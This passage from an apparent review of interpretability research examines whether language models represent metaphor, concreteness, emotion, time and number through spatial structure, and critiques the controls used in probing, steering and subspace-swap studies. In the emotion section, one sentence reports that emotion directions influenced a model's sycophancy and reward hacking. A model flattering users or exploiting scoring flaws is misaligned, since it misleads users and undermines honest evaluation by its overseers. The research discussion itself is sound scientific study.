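| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.640 | 0.212 | 0.727 | 0.077 | 0.235 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.807 | 0.227 | 0.924 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.711 | 0.447 | 0.849 | 0.542 | 0.673 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.691 | 0.406 | 0.826 | 0.405 | 0.601 |
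| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.830 | 0.287 | 0.852 | 0.672 | 0.735 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.843 | 0.079 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.900 |

The pooled subspace did better in all eight domains and all seven models. Li and colleagues conclude that it captures a general concept of metaphor.

Another explanation is that the pooled subspace had more training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 16-dimensional subspace has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers to adjust, while the smallest domain had only 255 training sentences. With so few examples, DAS could easily fit peculiarities of those sentences that do not carry over to new ones.

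To check this, Li and colleagues retrained the pooled subspace for Gemma 2 9B on less data, matched to the smallest domain. It still did better than the separate subspaces in five domains, with the largest advantage in depth (0.855 against 0.227). For substance, the difference was too small to be reliable. The separate subspaces did better for light and temperature. For temperature, the separate subspace scored 0.583 and the matched pooled one 0.447.

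Even this control may not fully equalise the amount of training data. The description could mean 255 sentences in total or 255 from each domain, and in the second case the pooled subspace still had eight times as many sentences as the smallest domain. The pooled subspace was also trained on other sentences from every domain on which it was tested. A stricter test of a general concept would train the subspace on seven domains and test it on the eighth.

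A simpler method gives better evidence for generality. Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation for literal sentences from the average for metaphorical ones, and added the difference to the activations of other sentences. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that literal sentences get the same average answer as metaphorical ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the difference computed from noun sentences ("The book is a puzzle") had an effect of 0.67 on literal adjective sentences. Adding the difference computed from adjective sentences had an effect of 0.23 on literal noun sentences. The difference computed from noun sentences must therefore capture something that metaphorical nouns and adjectives have in common.

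That common element could simply be the model's choice of label. The examples in the prompt show that the model will have to label the sentence, so it may already have computed the answer "metaphoric" by the full stop. DAS adjusts the subspace specifically to switch between the two labels, so a subspace that represented only the choice of label would do very well on this test. It would also work across all eight domains, because they share the same labels despite having different adjectives.

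Li and colleagues partly address this by using the same subspace on a task without labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence such as "The pavement was icy" and asked what "icy" meant. The model normally answered "extremely cold and slippery", but after they shifted the subspace towards metaphor, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". A subspace that represented only the word "metaphoric" should not have this effect.

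The effect on these free explanations was much weaker, though, and Li and colleagues had to multiply the shift by five. Another model judged whether each explanation was literal or metaphorical. The subspace made 12 to 47 per cent of literal explanations metaphorical, depending on the model tested, and 9 to 19 per cent of metaphorical ones literal. One of the researchers checked 100 of the judgements for Gemma and agreed with 79.

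Multiplying the shift also takes activations out of their usual range. Suppose the activation's position along one direction in the subspace is 2 and the average for metaphors is 4. An ordinary swap moves it to 4, but a shift five times as large moves it to 2 + 5 × (4 − 2) = 12. The model may never produce such a value when reading a real metaphor.

Even if the subspace does represent a general distinction between literal and metaphorical language, it need not involve a mapping from temperature to friendliness. A model with two separate senses of "icy", one for cold things and one for unfriendly people, would also need some way to choose between them. Changing that choice would make the model describe a pavement as unfriendly, whether it stored the two senses separately or derived the second from the first, so the result fits both accounts.

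The subspaces trained on temperature learned to distinguish "warm coffee" from "warm welcome", which are both warm, rather than hot from cold. To test for a mapping from temperature to friendliness, a researcher could use DAS to find a subspace that changes the model's answers about whether a bath is hot or cold, then insert its cold values while the model reads that Ana asked after a guest's family and carried his bags. The model should judge Ana to be less friendly if it applies a mapping from temperature, but its judgement should stay the same if it has separate senses.

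### A direction for concreteness

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied how models represent nouns that can be either concrete or abstract. For example, "window" is concrete in "the window was broken" and abstract in "a window of opportunity".

They gave four models 25,000 sentences from Wikipedia and asked them to rate how concrete a particular noun was in each, on a scale from 1 to 5. At every layer, they trained a probe on the activation at the end of the question to predict the noun's human rating in the norms of Brysbaert and colleagues. The probes' predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for the models' own answers. When the question contained only the noun and no sentence, the probes reached 0.98.

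The value of 0.98 may be too high. The sentences contained only 15,853 different nouns, so many nouns occurred more than once. If the same noun appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could have memorised the noun's rating instead of learning to recognise concreteness.

When the question included a sentence, the correlation peaked in the early layers and then fell. Ghosh and Jiang suggest that later layers increasingly reflect what the noun means in its sentence, which the norms ignore. To test this, they had GPT-5.1 write 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the probe's prediction and the noun's rating:

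δ = predicted concreteness in the sentence − human rating of the word alone

From layer 2 onwards, δ was positive for literal uses and negative for figurative ones. The separation was smaller for verbs, such as "grasping" in "grasping a ball" (literal) and "grasping an opportunity" (figurative).

Ghosh and Jiang then looked for a single direction. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation for nouns rated 2 or less from the average for nouns rated 4 or more, and they combined these differences across all layers to get the direction. They used no labels showing which sentences were figurative. They tested the direction on existing collections of figurative language by checking where each noun fell along it.

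On the VUA collection of metaphors, Llama 3.1 8B's direction separated literal from metaphorical uses with an AUC of 95.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A classifier trained on VUA itself, using all 4,096 numbers in the activation, reached 97.6. The direction also scored about 95 on two collections of idioms, but only 60.2 on one collection of metonymy, where a word stands for something closely connected with it. In "The city attacked the new policy", "city" stands for its residents. The word still refers to something concrete, so a concreteness direction should help less.

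Ghosh and Jiang conclude that later layers compress concreteness into one direction, because using two, three or four directions made the classification worse. But they averaged the scores from the directions, so adding a less useful direction would dilute the score from a good one even if the added direction contained further information about concreteness. A classifier that learned how much weight to give each direction would be a better test.

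Along this direction in Llama, a metaphorical "window" is closer to words like "justice" than a literal "window" is. So if the model reuses sensory structure when it processes "a window of opportunity", it also represents the word as less concrete. This is consistent with "window" having a separate, more abstract sense, but one direction can't show whether the model still represents details such as glass and frames.

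To find out whether the direction affects what models write, Ghosh and Jiang used steering, which adds a direction to activations to push the output one way:

h′ = h + αu

The magnitude of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Each model was asked to rewrite sentences "clearly and naturally", with α set to 40 for more literal rewrites and −40 for more figurative ones. Two people judged the rewrites, and the table gives the number that succeeded out of 100.

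| Model | Literal made figurative: steered | Unsteered | Figurative made literal: steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0 | 75 | 39 |

Steering turned "She struggled to push the heavy door open" into a sentence in which the door battled her attempts to open it. It also turned the sentence about the city into a literal one about its residents and businesses. The effect was larger from figurative to literal, but models often made that change without any steering.

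Ghosh and Jiang compared steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models steered in a random direction. A push of the same size in any direction might make a model's wording less ordinary, which could produce some of the 9 to 15 figurative rewrites. A random push seems less likely to make so many figurative sentences literal. Steering the figurative sentences with α set to −40 would have been another useful control, because it should reduce the number of literal rewrites.

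They acknowledge that the direction may contain other properties that correlate with concreteness. Abstract nouns are more common in formal writing, for example, so part of the effect could be a change of style. As with the steering check by Chlapanis and colleagues, the model's response to an added direction doesn't show that it normally relies on that direction.

### Emotion concepts

Emotions are a useful case because some theories ground abstract concepts in emotion instead of the senses. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), they found directions for emotions that generalise across contexts and causally influence the model's outputs. They call these "functional emotions", without implying that the model feels anything.

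The causal tests in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) went beyond the emotional tone of the text. The paper reports that the emotion directions affected the model's preferences, its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and its reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A direction that affects choices like these is unlikely to be just a store of emotional vocabulary.

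The evidence that the directions represent emotion concepts is weaker without the causal tests. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* repeated this procedure with new stories, but represented each story by the average of its words' fixed vectors, without running a language model on the text. These averages were enough to identify the emotions, even on new topics. A story about grief can mention funerals without using the word "grief". This method can't reproduce the steering results, however, because there is no model to steer.

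Other experiments tested emotion directions in models that outsiders can examine. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) identified the components that contribute to emotional expression and either removed or strengthened them. Removing or strengthening randomly chosen components had a negligible effect, averaged over ten selections. The input texts contained no emotion words, so differences in the model's activations came from the instruction to express an emotion.

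The size of a steering effect can be hard to interpret. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), emotion steering moved all nine models in the expected direction, but the measured change ranged from about 16 in one model to 7,591 in another at similar strengths. Much of this variation came from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point the same way, so a larger change doesn't mean that a model represents emotion more strongly or relies on it more.

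Steering can also damage the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model along a line from anger to joy. Three raters who didn't know which way each text had been steered all recognised the intended change in tone. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. The model responded to the direction in both cases, but the angry text is weak evidence of how it normally expresses anger.

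Khan and colleagues used stronger controls to test whether emotion directions affect judgements of sentiment, such as whether a tweet is positive or negative. They studied two small Qwen2.5 models and eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. For each emotion, they took the average activation for texts expressing it and subtracted the average for the other seven emotions. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

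Probes that used only these directions classified tweets correctly 88.7 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 90.7 per cent in the larger one. Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion subspace and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing 50 random subspaces. They also matched the removals for how much they changed the activations, which the experiment on concepts in Llama 3.1 70B did not do. Removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

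These small losses may understate how much the models use emotion, because matching usually limits how much of the subspace the researchers remove. Suppose the emotion subspace contains 10 per cent of an activation's squared length and a random subspace contains 1 per cent. If β is the fraction of the emotion component removed, the two changes are equal in size when:

β² × 0.10 = 0.01

This gives a β of about 0.32. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it means the test removes only about a third of the emotion component.

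Khan and colleagues also steered the models with a direction from negative to positive emotions. At least one of 50 random directions affected sentiment more than this direction did. After they removed patterns common in neutral text from the emotion direction, it had a larger effect than all 50. Ghosh and Jiang's concreteness direction might also have a larger effect than random directions, but a comparison with unsteered output can't show that.

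### When a feature's label is wrong

Researchers can also steer a model with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how reliable this is in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a public set of 32,768 features per layer, which another language model had labelled.

Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

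Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the model had to complete a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, suppressing the feature made it use words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Suppressing it interfered with writing the word but left the concept of a coffin intact, since the model could still express it in other words.

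A feature for "warmth" could mislead researchers in the same way. If suppressing it makes a model stop calling a welcome "warm", the model may have lost its use of heat to represent affection, or it may have lost only the word. If the model now calls the welcome "cordial", it is more likely to have lost only the word.

The strength of steering also matters. With a prompt about a favourite sport, a feature for tennis changed the answer from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6, and began to disrupt the grammar at 8. A researcher who tried only one strength could reach quite different conclusions about what these features represent, depending on the strength chosen.

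Ronge and colleagues' results show that a plausible label and a visible steering effect are not enough to establish a feature's meaning. We can't tell from them how often features fail, because the examples were chosen to show what can go wrong.

### Dormant pathways

Intervening on a learned subspace can change a model's answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur when the subspace combines information that later layers ignore with a normally inactive pathway.

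Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for metaphorical sentences and −1 for literal ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, later layers would make the model answer "metaphoric". The model uses other activations to distinguish the sentences.

DAS might learn the direction u = (0.707, 0.707), which lies halfway between the two axes. A literal sentence has activation h = (−1, 0) and a metaphorical one has s = (1, 0). Swapping their positions along u gives:

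u·s − u·h = 0.707 − (−0.707) = 1.414

h′ = (−1, 0) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, 1)

The swap has raised the second number from 0 to 1, so the model answers "metaphoric". It has done this by converting a difference in the first number, which the model doesn't use, into a change in the second that the model normally never makes. The hypothesis therefore predicts the new answer correctly even though the model doesn't use this subspace to recognise metaphors.

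Swapping the whole activation exposes the problem, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged. If swapping a small subspace has a much larger effect than swapping everything, the subspace may be working through a dormant pathway. Removal can have the same problem. Removing u from the literal activation gives (−0.5, 0.5), which again activates the second number.

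Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The arithmetic shows that a dormant pathway is possible, so the disagreement is about how to recognise one and how often it occurs. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace swaps altogether, but they ask for additional evidence that the model uses the subspace. Comparing the subspace swap with a swap of the whole activation would provide some.

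Li and colleagues chose the full stop because swapping its whole activation had a large effect, so the model uses something at that point. But they do not compare the two kinds of swap on the same sentences. The nearest comparison is on sentences that models had labelled wrongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the subspace corrected 71 per cent of these answers, while adding the full average difference between metaphorical and literal activations corrected 54 per cent. Changing the subspace also did better in three of the other six models. This could be a sign of dormant pathways, but the methods also differ in that the subspace method replaces the original value, while the other adds the same amount whatever that value was.

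### Alignments that fit any hypothesis

DAS allows only linear subspaces, although a model may represent information in more complicated ways. It would seem natural to let the method learn curved arrangements too. A general version would use a reversible function φ to rewrite each activation as a list of variables, swap one variable, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one variable taken from φ(s))

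Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this makes the test vacuous unless researchers restrict φ. A flexible enough φ can make almost any hypothesis fit.

A small example shows why. A model has the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four sentences, and it answers "literal" for 1 and 3 and "metaphoric" for 2 and 4. The function can rewrite them as pairs:

| Activation | Rewritten as | Model's answer |
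|---|---|---|
| 1 | (literal, a) | Literal |
| 2 | (metaphoric, a) | Metaphoric |
| 3 | (literal, b) | Literal |
| 4 | (metaphoric, b) | Metaphoric |

To swap the first variable from activation 2 into activation 1, the researcher changes (literal, a) to (metaphoric, a). Converting this back gives activation 2, and the model answers "metaphoric". Every such swap succeeds, so the IIA is 1.0. But the function has only sorted the activations by the answers they lead to, so the swaps would succeed even if the model reached those answers by counting letters.

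Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. With nonlinear functions, they reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in untrained models with random weights, about as high as the best results Li and colleagues obtained with linear subspaces in trained models.

Restricting DAS to linear subspaces makes it much less able to find spurious structure, but it can also make DAS miss information that the model represents nonlinearly. Suppose a model represents a sentence as hot when two numbers have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and as cold when their signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Swapping only the second number from a hot sentence into a cold one works half the time: (1, −1) becomes hot if the new number is 1 but stays cold if it is −1. Swapping both numbers always works, but it also carries over whatever else they represent. A more flexible method could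 find such information, but it could also find patterns that the model doesn't use.

Even a linear subspace with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers could fit some patterns by chance. Researchers can measure this by running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, or on sentences with shuffled labels. If the IIA stayed high on new sentences in either case, the search itself would be producing the result. Li and colleagues report neither control, nor a comparison with random subspaces, so it is hard to say how much of an IIA of 0.64 or 0.84 comes from what the models learned about metaphor.

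## Spatial structure in representations of time and number

Researchers cite time and number most often as abstract domains that people understand through space. English speakers describe a deadline as approaching and 98 as close to 100. Language models arrange years, weekdays and numbers on lines, circles and helices in activation space, and researchers have intervened on several of these arrangements. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models also understand time and number through space.

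That conclusion rests on a confusion between spatial form and spatial content. A representation has spatial form if its activations make a recognisable shape when plotted. It has spatial content if it draws on the model's representation of where physical things are, such as a cup above a table. Activations are lists of numbers, so anyone can plot them as points, and the points will make some shape. A chart of monthly rainfall also has a shape, but that shape doesn't show where the rain fell.

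### Years on a line, weekdays on a circle

The simplest shape is a line. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in activation space for the latitude and longitude of places and for historical dates, such as the year someone died. A linear probe can only detect a line, so its success at predicting dates means that the year varies along some direction. It would also find a line for house prices if the model represented them.

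Weekdays repeat, so a circle suits them better. If k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, each day's position is:

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In some groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months lay in calendar order around the circle. A point's first coordinate on a circle limits what its second can be, whereas a town's latitude reveals little about its longitude. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

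To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 questions about days of the week, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about the same as guessing.

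They then intervened on the activation at the word for the starting day or month in Mistral and Llama. After using a probe to find the circle within the five directions along which the activations varied most, they moved the activation to another day or month's position on the circle and set the rest of it to its average over all the questions. If the question asked for two days after Monday, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from "Wednesday" to "Saturday". In early layers, the intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the position's angle.

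These two models therefore use the circle to identify which day or month a question is about. The experiment doesn't show how they count forward from that day or month.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B counts forward through days and months by rotating around a circle. Each day of the week would be a seventh of a turn, so adding two days would mean rotating about 103 degrees. They found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

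Distributed alignment search found subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, all at the last token of the question. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number to add gave the expected answer over 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often and swapping the answer now worked, so the model had evidently combined the two inputs at that point. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25, so the model seems to compute the answer before arranging it on a circle.

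The best evidence comes from swaps between tasks. Feucht and colleagues inserted the subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model uses ordinary sums for both tasks, it should then have answered "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it answered ordinary questions about months correctly. The same method worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40 per cent accuracy.

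They also tried the reverse, inserting the subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model gave the predicted total, here 14, in over 60 per cent of such cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. If it had already wrapped the total round the year, it should have answered 2. Two questions with the same answer, September, but different totals also gave different numbers, 9 and 21.

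Intervening on Llama 3.1 8B in one domain produces a specific, predicted answer in another, which shows that the model handles calendar arithmetic with machinery it also uses for numbers. Nobody appears to have this kind of evidence for temperature and friendliness. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in all four tasks to the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18. But this machinery is for adding numbers in base 10, and nothing in the experiment connects it to physical space. It also distinguishes 14 from 15, which is more than Walsh's common system for "more" and "less" would need to do.

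The two studies examined different models, but their results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word for the day or month, whereas Feucht and colleagues found that the addition happens at the end of the question. Later layers may use the circle to identify the month and then convert it to a number.

### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

If a model represented the week as a continuous path, a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday should also represent a time, perhaps late on Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B. Its activations for "very early" on a given day lay slightly towards the previous day, and those for "very late" lay towards the next.

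Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether such shifts matter. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that gave 22 different clock times on each day of the week. The shifts appeared again but were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

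They then steered the model as it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The table shows how far the predicted hour moved when they changed the activation at the weekday by equal amounts in different directions.

| Direction of the change | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the circle, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours (about a minute) |
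| Off the circle, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the circle, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |
| Random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |

The model represents the time of day and uses it, but not by moving the activation round the circle of weekdays. The positions between weekdays on the circle did not represent uncertainty about the day either. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation inwards from one of the two days rather than round the circle towards the other.

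Gupta and colleagues also pushed activations steadily round the circle in layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between them, as if the circle were seven separate states. The change was smoother when they pushed in layer 28, near the output, which may explain why earlier researchers thought the circle was continuous. Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the steps in layer 2, because the predictions for weekday names account for part of the pattern. Weekdays are also a discrete set, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

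Seven separate states can still form a circle. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that cyclical arrangements can arise from correlations in the training data, and a simple example with the seasons shows how. Suppose a model learns vectors whose dot products match how similar the seasons' contexts are in text. The dot product is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors fit, apart from rounding:

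| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Summer | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Autumn | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Winter | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The first number is the same for every season, and the other two put the seasons on a circle in calendar order. Any other vectors with these dot products would form the same shape, possibly rotated or reflected. The circle follows from writers using "spring" in contexts more like those of "summer" than those of "autumn", so a model can learn it without information about where anything is.

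### Numbers as a helix

Numbers seem a better case for spatial content, because many psychologists think that people represent them along a mental number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more complicated shape in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

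The first term is a line. Each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

To test whether the models use this shape, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the right one. They measured how much this raised the correct answer's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. They compared the helix with the whole activation, the main directions of variation, the circles without the line, and a polynomial (a, a², a³ and so on). The table gives the largest effect of each in any layer as a percentage of the whole activation's effect. A value above 100 means the approximation raised the logit more than the activation itself did.

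| Task | Helix (%) | Circles only (%) | Polynomial (%) | Main directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 37 | 74 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 39 | 83 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 83 | 96 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Remainder when dividing a by 2 | 113 | 114 | 90 | 102 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 44 | 71 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the whole activation, and the circles alone had 82 per cent. The polynomial, which changes smoothly with the size of the number, had only 37 per cent. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a random order, it had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

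On the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, 37 is in exactly the same position as 47, because both numbers end in 7. The number 38, which is next to 37 on a number line, is in a different position. These circles look more like a product of writing numbers in base 10 than of thinking about length. Size still matters, because 37 and 47 are in different positions on the circle with a period of 100. For division, the polynomial did as well as the helix, so the model may rely more on size in some tasks than in others.

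Other research has found patterns closer to a mental number line. People take longer to decide which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found a parallel in models, whose activations for the numbers 1 to 9 become less similar as the numbers get further apart. This similarity also depends on the ratio between the numbers, as people's response times do. They studied four models, including BERT and a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, but did not intervene on any of them.

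Zhang and Rayz (2025) found a similar result for time in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*. They gave four models a date to treat as the present and asked how close various events were to it, from 0 to 1. All four rated present events highest and events up to 50 years away lower. A model could produce these ratings by subtracting one year from another. The question also contained the word "close", which English speakers use for both time and distance, so a model could answer it without drawing on anything about physical distance.

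### Counting characters in a line of text

Some quantities are spatial to a human reader but not to a language model. Many documents have a fixed line width, so a new line starts when the next word won't fit. A person can see the space running out, but a model receives only tokens and has to work out how many characters are already on the line.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a limited line width. In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a new line. If the next word is "tin" instead, the model continues on the same line.

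Averaged over many texts, the activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists like a helix. Six dimensions contain 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. The researchers set this subspace to zero in a single early layer and compared the result with removing random six-dimensional subspaces. Removing the character-count subspace made the model much worse at predicting new lines but had little effect on its other predictions.

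They also changed the count directly. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for 42 characters and μ_c is the average for c characters, the intervention is:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Substituting only the six dimensions at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers, was enough to change whether the model started a new line before "aluminum". Together, the removal and the substitution provide strong evidence that the model uses the subspace to count characters, because the removal affected the expected predictions while sparing others, and the substitution changed the answer in a predictable way.

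Gurnee and colleagues compare some of the features that track a line's character count to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Like place cells, these features each cover part of a range. One, for example, is active when the line has between about 35 and 55 characters. The model gets the count by adding up the lengths of tokens, so it arrives at a position on the page through arithmetic. If anything, this reverses the direction that conceptual metaphor theory predicts, since the model represents a spatial quantity through number.

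The curve also makes practical sense because it runs through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without large activations. Fitting 150 counts on a straight line would require either very large activations or very small gaps between counts. The curve also lets an attention head compare two quantities by rotating one curve to line up with another. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku align the character count with a slightly larger line width, so they respond when the line is nearly full.

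Such a curve can arise from simple attraction and repulsion between points. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers have found in representations of colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. Colours and dates have little in common except that some are closer to each other than others, so we can't tell from the shape which of them, if either, a model represents through space.

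Training a model to reproduce the shape is also less effective than training it on the task. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned on line-breaking made an average error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 for one fine-tuned to arrange character counts on an idealised helix.

### Where the cup is

To find out whether models use physical space to represent time or number, researchers first need to know how models represent physical space. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 3.2 3B, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table" with 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

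The directions for these relations also seemed to be arranged spatially, with "above" opposite "below" and at right angles to "left". Tehenan and colleagues added the vectors for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". After they reduced the activations to a few main dimensions, the sum was on average 6 degrees from the expected vector across four such diagonals. In the full activation space, the average angle was 67 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. The model's representation of position therefore contains some of this geometry, but also much that doesn't fit it.

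They then added each direction to the model's activations and asked where the object was. The model named the direction they had added in 74.3 per cent of 600 cases overall, but the results varied greatly:

| Direction added | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the space when it generates text. However, they counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the right word, so a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would also have scored 100. They also report no comparison with random directions. A question whose answer depends on position but does not name it would be a more convincing test. For example, a leak in a cup should wet the table if the cup is above it, so a model that represents the cup as below the table should answer that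 the table stays dry.

### What would be evidence of spatial content

One test is whether the subspace for literal position overlaps with the one for time. A researcher could find the first from sentences about cups and tables and the second from sentences about dates, then calculate:

overlap = variation between dates inside the position subspace / total variation between dates

Representations can have similar shapes without overlapping. Suppose a model represents cups on three shelves as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday as (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Both sets are evenly spaced along a line, but the lines lie on different axes, so their overlap is 0. Setting the first number to zero would erase the difference between the shelves and leave the days unchanged.

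Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern for number. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the activations for numbers had nearly the same arrangement whether a sentence was about counting, comparing or adding, but the overlap between the subspaces for different tasks was usually below 0.2. That overlap may not be negligible, because a random subspace with 20 out of 4,000 dimensions would contain only 0.005 of the variation on average. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap between position and time with the overlap between position and another quantity that varies by degree, such as price. If both were equally high, a general scale for magnitude would explain the result as well as space would.

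Shared words could also produce overlap between space and time. In English, a shop can be before the bridge and lunch can be before the meeting, and both roads and films can be long. A subspace that represented only these words would appear in both domains. Researchers can reduce this problem by using plain dates and clock times to find the subspace for time.

Transfer between the domains would be stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model uses the overlap. For example, a researcher could find a direction from near to far using sentences about houses and mills, then add it while the model reads that today is 3 May and Ana's exam is on 9 May. If the model represents time through distance, it should answer as though Ana has more days left to study, while its answers about the price of the exam should stay the same. It would be even better to predict a specific date, as in the experiment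 where a sum of 14 became February.

The last test is for asymmetry: removing literal position should harm judgements of time more than the reverse.

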